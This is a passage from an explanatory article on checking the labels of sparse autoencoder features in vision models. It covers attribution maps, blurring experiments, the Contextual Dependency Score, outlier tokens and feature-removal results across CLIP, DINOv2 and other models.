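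The model never trained on mostly empty images, so an activation that recovers slowly on a blank canvas may reflect the strange background rather than missing evidence. A blank canvas also consists almost entirely of plain patches, where outlier tokens tend to appear. Activation ranking is easy to beat because it doesn't try to find the patches that produced an activation.

### Despair, armour and the number three

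AttnLRP traces the "despair" feature's activation at the floor back to the spilled pills. Han and colleagues report that this feature is active only when pills appear together with a frowning face. Similarly, they report that a "roaring face" feature requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

A map for one image can't establish such a requirement, as the table of p × q and (p + q)/2 shows. Han and colleagues would need to remove the pills and the face separately, or find photographs that contain only one of them.

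The "three" feature in layer 22 is a more convincing example because the content that activates it varies so much between images. Its most active patches seem arbitrary, but the attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Looking at single patches, such as part of a dog, would almost certainly not reveal this pattern, even if the exact label needs more testing.

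The layer 20 feature "Knight in armour" is a less extreme case. Its top patches come from pictures of knights, so someone who looked at the whole images would come close to the right name. The attribution maps narrow down the meaning by highlighting the metal and its patterns rather than the surroundings.

Features of the [CLS] token have no top patch. The images that activate such a feature most strongly can still suggest what it detects, but not which parts of the image activate it. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* gives the example of a "green image" feature, which attribution traces to green areas across the whole scene.

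### How many features are misleading

To estimate how common non-local features are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 SAE features in each layer by hand. They flagged a feature if its most active patches didn't match the patches that attribution highlighted. They found very few before layer 9, all of them [CLS] features. The share rose sharply in higher layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

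At the peak, layer 22, about 86% of the features were not flagged. This fits the gradient measurements, in which late tokens still depend most on their own patches. If the 100 features were a random sample, 14 flagged features would be consistent with a true share of roughly 8% to 22%. Layer 22 also had the highest of 24 noisy counts, so its true share is probably somewhat lower than 14%.

The sample wasn't random, though. Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, and in a common version of this design, the first features must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. These early features tend to be broad and activate often. "Three" is feature 14 and "knight in armour" is feature 69, both within the first 100, while "despair" is feature 6,824. The share could be higher or lower among later features.

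[CLS] features count as non-local because their token has no position, so the share of misleading *patch* features at layer 22 may be below 14%. But the count may also miss some misleading features. For example, a feature that is active on a dog's ear but depends on the whole dog would probably not look inconsistent enough to be flagged. Han and colleagues call their manual labelling inherently subjective. The count also relies on AttnLRP maps, so errors in them would change the result. It covers only one CLIP model, so the 14% may not hold for other vision transformers.

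### Blurring the patches directly

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) changed the pixels without using attribution. The model was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Sharma trained an SAE on its last feature map, a 7 by 7 grid, and chose eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 places where it was most active and blurred different parts of the image.

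| Blurred region | Average drop in the feature's activation | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most active patch | 0.310 | 1.5% |
| Random other patch | 0.033 | 0.5% |
| Most active patch and its neighbours (3 by 3) | 1.578 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 by 3 region | 0.286 | 4.5% |

The most active patch mattered much more than a random one, so its position was informative. But blurring it alone caused only a fifth of the drop from blurring it together with its neighbours. Sharma concludes that the visual evidence often includes the surrounding context, and describes several features as combinations of a part and its context.

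The features differ considerably. For one that responds mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, blurring the single patch caused 46% of the drop that blurring the larger region did. For one that responds to windows on business jets, it caused only 8%, possibly because a row of windows extends over several patches.

Features in ConvNeXt, which has no attention, also depend on context, so this dependence is not unique to vision transformers. In a convolutional network, however, it is reasonable to look near a patch for the evidence missing from it. Blurring a random 3 by 3 region reduced the activation almost as much as blurring the most active patch, but some of those random regions may have overlapped that patch.

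Sharma also suppressed the features inside the network. Suppressing a feature at all 49 positions lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average and changed no predictions, whereas blurring the 3 by 3 region lowered the score by 4.503. Most single features therefore had little effect on the prediction, unlike in the "blue feathers" example. With only eight hand-picked features in one model, we can't say which result is more typical.

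### Mapping final tokens back to the image

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, build a tracing step into a classifier for medical images. The model doesn't classify from the [CLS] token. It gives each final patch token e_i a weight α_i, and the weights add up to 1. The score of class c is then a sum with one term per patch token:

$$\ell_c=b_c+\sum_i \alpha_i\,W_c^{\top}e_i$$

W_c is the classifier's weight vector for the class and b_c is a constant. Another training term pushes the weights to concentrate on a few tokens. The sum shows exactly how much each final token contributes, but not which input patches supplied the information.

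To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues train a second network on pairs of vectors, a patch's initial token and its final token. The network produces a "context" vector that should represent what the final token contains beyond its own patch. They compare this vector with every patch's initial token and highlight the patches whose tokens are most similar to it.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps with insertion and deletion, this time measuring the predicted class instead of a single feature. Deletion removes the highlighted regions first, so a low score is better. The gap between the two scores, averaged over four datasets, was 0.216 for SAP-ViT, 0.143 for LIME (which works by hiding image regions) and 0.132 for attention rollout. On chest X-rays of pneumonia, LIME did better than SAP-ViT, with 0.248 against 0.130. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evidence in these X-rays may be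 too spread out for a method that favours a few patches.

To make the context vector comparable to the image patches, training pushes it toward the initial token of *the same patch*, although it should represent what that patch lacks. The tracing maps may therefore point back to the token's own position too often, which is a problem for local reading. They also favor nearby patches, because their position embeddings are similar. A patch can even get a high score because it looks similar, without having influenced the token.

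Removing the bias toward the same patch lowered the gap on brain scans from 0.333 to 0.087, so this bias helps the maps predict what the classifier relies on. But the tests don't include a version that only highlights the patches with the largest weights, so they don't show whether tracing improves on local reading. The comparison with LIME and rollout also involves two different classifiers. Zhang and colleagues describe the tracing as approximate and not causal.

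### Checking a label

Each of these methods tests only part of what a label claims, so someone checking an SAE feature's label could combine them as follows.

1. **Look at the token.** Note the layer and the token where the feature is most active. If it is a [CLS] token, a register or an outlier, ignore the appearance of its patch.
2. **Write down two labels.** Base one on the most active patches alone and the other on the whole images. Include images with moderate activation, since the top few can be unrepresentative. If the two labels agree, the feature may be local, but the earlier "dog" example shows that agreement isn't proof.
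3. **Trace the activation.** Apply AttnLRP to the activation at that token, and repeat with Integrated Gradients and at least two baselines. Regions that appear in all the maps are the best candidates for a test.
4. **Remove the evidence.** Blur the highlighted regions in the original image and measure the activation at the same token. Then blur only the token's own patch, and then random regions of the same size. If the activation survives without the floor but nearly disappears without the pills, "floor" is the wrong label.
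5. **Test combinations.** When attribution highlights two things, remove each one separately and then both. If removing either one switches the feature off, it needs both.
6. **Add the evidence elsewhere.** Paste the highlighted regions into an ordinary photograph where the feature is inactive, which is closer to the training data than a blank canvas. To test the token's own patch, keep it fixed and change what surrounds it, as the Contextual Dependency Score in the next section does.
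7. **Try to predict new cases.** Before looking at the activations, use the label to predict which of a new set of images will activate the feature. Include near misses, such as pills without a frowning face, and images that share only the background.
8. **Suppress the feature separately.** This tests how the model uses the feature, not what activates it. If nothing changes, the label may still be correct, because other features may carry the same information.

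Blurring also creates unusual images, so the removal step is worth repeating with another method, such as filling the region with texture from the same photograph. If the two methods give different results, the feature's label should remain provisional.

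## Testing features by shifting what surrounds a patch

Blurring a patch shows whether a feature depends on the patch's pixels. The opposite test leaves those pixels unchanged and changes what surrounds them. Ro and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the "dog" feature, automated this test and applied it to every feature of several SAEs.

### Two crops of one picture

The test uses two overlapping crops of the same image. A model such as CLIP-L/14 divides a 224-pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide.

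1. Resize the image to 238 by 238 pixels, one patch more than the model accepts in each direction.
2. Cut one 224-pixel crop from the top left corner and another from the bottom right corner.
3. Run the model on each crop separately.
4. Compare the tokens of the 15 by 15 block of patches that appears in both crops.

These 225 patches have identical pixels in both crops, but their context and positions differ. Each crop has 31 patches along two of its edges that the other crop lacks. Each shared patch is also one row higher and one column further left in the second crop, so it gets a different position embedding. Ro and colleagues call this method Shifted Context Crop.

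If a feature depended only on the pixels of the patch where it is active, its activation map over the shared patches would be the same in both crops.

### How far an activation moves

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures the difference between the two maps. It treats them as two ways of piling up the same amount of earth, and finds the least work that turns one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Each map is first divided by its total so that it adds up to 1. If t_ab is the amount that travels from patch a to patch b, and d(a, b) is the distance between them in patches, then

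$$\text{EMD}(M_1,M_2)=\min_{t\ge 0}\sum_{a,b}t_{ab}\,d(a,b),\qquad \sum_b t_{ab}=M_1(a),\quad \sum_a t_{ab}=M_2(b)$$

The two conditions on the right make the transport start from the first map and end at the second.

The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) averages this distance over the five images that activate the feature most strongly. It also divides by the diagonal of the shared grid, so that models with different grids can be compared:

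$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big)}{g\sqrt{2}}$$

Here g is the width of the shared grid, which is 15 for CLIP-L/14.

Suppose a feature is active at a single patch in the first crop, and at a different patch, 3 columns across and 4 rows down, in the second. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the score for this image is 5/(15√2), or about 0.24. If only half of the activation had moved there, the distance would be 2.5 and the score about 0.12.

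Ro and colleagues treat a CDS above 0.20 as high for CLIP-L/14, which corresponds to an average move of 4.2 patches. With only five images, a single image can decide how a feature is classified. A feature that makes the five-patch jump in all five images is above the threshold, but if it jumps in four and stays in place in the fifth, its CDS is 0.19 and it counts as stable.

The five images may also be unrepresentative, because a feature's strongest activations may come mostly from outlier tokens even if the feature usually activates on ordinary ones.

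Dividing each map by its total also removes information about the feature's strength. If the second crop cut off some of the pills and a "despair" feature fell to a tenth of its strength at the same floor patch, the two maps would be identical after the division and the score would be 0.

### Outlier tokens change places

The idea for the score came from outlier tokens. Ro and colleagues suspected that a patch becomes an outlier because of its surroundings and position as well as its own content. To test this, they compared the [CLS] token's attention maps for the two crops of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with separate maps for outliers and ordinary tokens.

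In the last layer of CLIP-L/14, attention to outliers moved 4.41 patches on average, compared with 1.33 for ordinary tokens. The figures were 5.39 and 2.50 in CLIP-B/16, and 5.18 and 1.49 in CLIP-L/14-336px, a version of the larger model for 336-pixel images.

Outliers clearly move, but the comparison exaggerates the contrast with ordinary tokens. Attention to ordinary tokens covers many patches, so a change at one of them barely affects the average. If one patch's share of attention moves ten patches away, the EMD is only 0.1 when attention is spread evenly over 100 patches, but 10 when it is all on one outlier.

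Outlier positions also don't seem to be random. Two random positions on a 15 by 15 grid are nearly 8 patches apart on average, well above 4.41. However, when an image has several outliers, EMD pairs them to minimize the total distance, which would lower the result even if their positions were random.

Ro and colleagues also tried larger shifts with CLIP-L/14-336px. As the shift grew from one patch to six, the movement of ordinary attention rose from 1.49 to 1.96 patches. Outlier movement rose from 5.18 patches to 6.88 at a four-patch shift, then fell to 5.53 at six. Ro and colleagues suggest that it fell because the smaller overlap leaves too little context for clear outliers to form. A simpler reason is that the shared grid shrinks from 23 to 18 patches across, which leaves less room to move. Relative to the width of the grid, outliers moved further with a six-patch shift than with a one-patch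 shift.

The same contrast appeared in other kinds of model. In DINOv2 Base, attention to outliers moved 6.96 patches, compared with 0.61 for ordinary tokens. The figures were 5.97 and 0.38 in DeiT-III, and 7.18 and 3.75 in SigLIP2. The DINOv2 result is slightly surprising, because Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the three largest sizes of that model. Ro and colleagues chose a separate norm cutoff for each model, so the two groups may not have counted the same tokens as outliers.

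### How many features are unstable

Ro and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on patch tokens from the last layer of each of the three CLIP models. This type of SAE keeps only the largest activations in each batch, here an average of 30 per token. Most features had a low CDS, but the histograms also had separate peaks at high values. They set each model's threshold between the main peak and those at higher values.

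| Model | CDS threshold | Equivalent average move | Features above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 patches | 7,247 of 24,576 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 patches | 4,881 of 32,768 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.13 | 4.2 patches | 10,445 of 32,768 | 32% |

The last two models have the same architecture and nearly the same threshold measured in patches, yet the share of high-CDS features doubles at the higher resolution. The share can therefore differ even between CLIP models of the same size.

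High-CDS features are mostly active on outliers. In CLIP-L/14, their average activation was 171.55 on outlier tokens and 2.69 on ordinary tokens, while low-CDS features averaged 25.40 and 52.44. If these are totals for each group, high-CDS features account for 87% of the activation on outliers but about 5% on ordinary tokens. Someone who excludes outliers would therefore see much less of these features than their 15% share suggests.

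In Ro and colleagues' examples, low-CDS features have compact activation maps and respond to similar things in different images. High-CDS features have diffuse maps, and the images that activate them most strongly often have less in common, though some of these features seem to have a consistent theme. Images that look very different can still activate the same meaningful feature, as with the "three" feature.

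### Removing each group of features

If low-CDS features describe places in the image and high-CDS features describe the whole scene, then removing each group should affect different tasks. Ro and colleagues removed a group S by subtracting its part of the SAE's reconstruction from every patch token v:

$$v_{\text{removed}}=v-\sum_{j\in S}f_j(v)\,w_j$$

Here f_j(v) is the activation of feature j and w_j is its direction in the dictionary. They then trained linear models on the altered tokens for three tasks: classifying ImageNet images from the average token, segmenting images from ADE20K, and estimating depth on NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes.

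| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.82% | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | High CDS | 75.54% | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | Low CDS | 64.86% | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | None | 80.82% | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | High CDS | 81.28% | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | Low CDS | 78.30% | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.69% | 24.89 | 0.806 |
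| | High CDS | 82.11% | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | Low CDS | 82.89% | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-CDS features cut the segmentation score by 38% to 55% and made depth estimates worse in every model. Removing the high-CDS features hardly affected segmentation and slightly improved depth estimates. The Base versions of DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2 followed the same pattern for segmentation. In DeiT-III, for example, the score fell from 26.48 to 8.38 without the low-CDS features and to 26.26 without the high-CDS ones.

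These results fit the idea that low-CDS features contain the local information, but we would expect much the same results if CDS only separated features of ordinary tokens from features of outlier tokens. Low-CDS features supply most of the activation on ordinary tokens, which cover nearly the whole image, so removing those features leaves little to segment with. High-CDS features are mostly active on a few outlier tokens, which matter little for segmentation.

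A useful control would be to remove random features that are active as often and as strongly as the features being tested. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* uses a similar control for a different question. Switching off about 20 features that encode a patch's row and column destroyed most of the spatial structure in the tokens, while switching off matched random features left it nearly intact.

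Subtraction also leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the token. This error was about 18% of the variance in CLIP-L/14, and it can contain a lot of information. In the same study of position, switching off the row and column features of a ViT-B reduced the accuracy of predicting a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%. Adding the reconstruction error back restored accuracy to 57–93% across the models tested. Performance that remains after removing a token's low-CDS features therefore can't be attributed entirely to its high-CDS features.

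The classification results are harder to explain. In CLIP-L/14-336px, removing either the high-CDS or the low-CDS features improved accuracy, and removing the low-CDS features improved it more. Removal can't add information about the image, so the remaining tokens must have been easier for a linear classifier to use. Ro and colleagues suggest that high-CDS features become more useful for classification as models grow or take larger images. Their tests of other models partly support this. In DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2, removing the low-CDS features always lowered accuracy, but by less in the larger versions.

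The split may also work less well in this model. Its low-CDS features were more active on outliers (89.31) than on ordinary tokens (50.89), the reverse of the other two CLIP models. Ro and colleagues think the model has learned local features for plain backgrounds, where outliers tend to form. Removing the low-CDS features would then also remove much of the background, which might help a classifier that averages all tokens.

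The small improvements in the table are less certain than the large drops, because each figure is the best of five runs with randomly chosen training settings, selected by validation score. The depth results are also harder to interpret because the linear model received the unaltered [CLS] token at every patch, so it still had information about the whole scene after the high-CDS features were removed.

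### Position changes along with context

Shifting the crop gives a shared patch a new position as well as new neighbours at the crop's edge, so context may not be the only cause of an unstable activation. Position can have a large effect by itself. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* reports that shuffling the row and column features among the patches, without changing the image, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points in four models. A one-patch shift is a much smaller change, since neighbouring positions have similar embeddings. But it could still affect which patch becomes an outlier, because outliers are more common near the edges of an image and the shift changes which patches are there.

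*Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) found that the final tokens of vision transformers contain a component that depends on position and stays nearly the same from image to image. Suppose a feature responds only to this component and is always active in the eighth row and eighth column. When the picture shifts by one patch, the feature stays where it was, so it moves by one row and one column relative to the shared patches. Its score is √2/(15√2) = 1/15, or about 0.07, which is far below the threshold. The feature would therefore count as local even though it doesn't respond to the content of its patch.

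One could separate the effects of position and context by keeping the crop in place and replacing only the patches along its edge with patches from another photograph. The positions would stay the same while the context changed, but the altered images would look less natural.

The problem should be smaller in models such as DINOv3 that use rotary position embeddings. These models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on row and column, instead of adding position embeddings to the tokens. Attention therefore depends on the offset between two patches, and a shift doesn't change the offsets among the shared patches. Absolute position still has some influence. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* reports that, in four such models, the row or column of a patch could be predicted from an early layer with 95–100% accuracy at the border of the image, but only 14–56% in the interior.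 The edge of the image seems to act as a reference point, and shifting the crop moves that edge.

### Distant evidence in a fixed place

A feature can depend on distant evidence and still have a low CDS. For example, a "despair" feature might be active on a patch of floor because of pills in the middle of the picture. Both crops contain the pills and the floor, so the feature may be active on the same patch both times and score near 0. In CLIP-L/14, the shift replaces only 31 of 256 patches, all at the edge, so most distant evidence appears in both crops.

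Such features seem to exist. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes "Elsewhere" features in DINO, which are active on patches outside an object but stop being active when the object is removed from the image. A feature for a rabbit, for example, might be active on the grass around it. For many ImageNet classes, one of these is among the features that matter most for recognising the class. Neither paper tests this, but an "Elsewhere" feature that covers the same background in both crops would get a low CDS even though its evidence is entirely outside the patches where it is active.

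A high CDS may also have other causes. An SAE processes each token separately, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) finds that this breaks up features' activation maps, leaving gaps where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest activations, so a slight change in a token could move an activation across the cutoff and open or close a gap. Some of the movement CDS measures may therefore come from the SAE instead of the vision transformer.

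The paper proposes an SAE that estimates part of each patch's features from the neighbouring patches. Its activation maps are more coherent, but the SAE also mixes some information across patches, so a feature's activation at a patch no longer depends only on that patch's token.

CDS measures how unstable a feature's location is. A high score is a good reason not to name the feature from its brightest patch, because that patch may change when the image shifts slightly. Even when the score is low, the evidence may lie outside that patch.

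### Comparison with the hand count

In CLIP-L/14, 15% of features have a high CDS, and Han and colleagues flagged 14% by hand in layer 22 of a CLIP model of the same size. The figures are probably close by coincidence, because the two studies counted different things.

| | Hand count | CDS |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a non-local feature | Most active patches don't match the attribution map | Activation map moves between crops |
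| Features examined | First 100 in the layer | All 32,768 |
| Layer | 22 | 24 (the last) |
| Type of SAE | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| [CLS] features | Included | Excluded |

The two models also have different weights, since Han and colleagues used an openly trained reproduction of CLIP. The choice of layer could matter a lot, because patch tokens can change considerably at the end of a network.

Even with the same model and SAE, the two methods could pick out different features. A feature that is always active on the floor because of nearby pills would be flagged by hand but have a low CDS. A feature that responds to a small patch of texture could have a high CDS without being flagged by hand, if the texture repeats across a wall and the activation jumps from one copy to another. Adding the two shares together would be wrong because nobody knows how much the two groups of features overlap.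 Computing CDS for the features that Han and colleagues flagged would measure that overlap.

### One patch in many views

CDS compares two views of a patch. Wang and Ma (2026), in *A Patch is More Than a Token*, collected 32 additional views of each patch and studied how its final token varied in four sizes of DINOv3. The views were crops of different sizes and shapes, with the patch in different positions.

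They used 16 of the resulting tokens to find the main directions in which the token moves away from its usual state, the one it has in the uncropped image. These directions define a small region around the usual token. They then checked how close the other 16 tokens were to this region:

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\text{squared distance to the region}}{\text{squared distance to the usual token}}$$

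Both distances are squared and summed over the 16 held-out tokens. If the total is 10 for distances to the usual token and 2.5 for distances to the region, coverage is 75%.

In a test on 4,096 patches, coverage was 71% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. It fell to 7–12% with directions taken from a different patch, and to 2% or less with random directions. A second set of 4,096 patches gave almost the same results. A token's variation between views therefore follows a pattern specific to the patch.

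The study provides weaker evidence about context because enlarging or stretching a crop also changes the pixels inside the patch, whereas shifting the crop keeps them identical. Coverage is a proportion of a token's variation, so it could be 75% whether the token barely changed or changed almost completely. Wang and Ma found that most of the variation lies along about two directions, but they arranged the crops in eight directions around the patch. That arrangement is itself two-dimensional, so it may partly explain the result.

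Some of the variation is useful. When Wang and Ma combined the usual token with 16 other views, the share of points matched correctly between outdoor photographs rose by 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points, while segmentation scores on ADE20K rose by less than one point. This evidence comes from a single preprint on one family of models, and it doesn't show which SAE features change from view to view because it concerns whole tokens. It is still a reason to compute a feature's activation map from several crops before naming the feature, since a single map shows each token in only one of its possible states.
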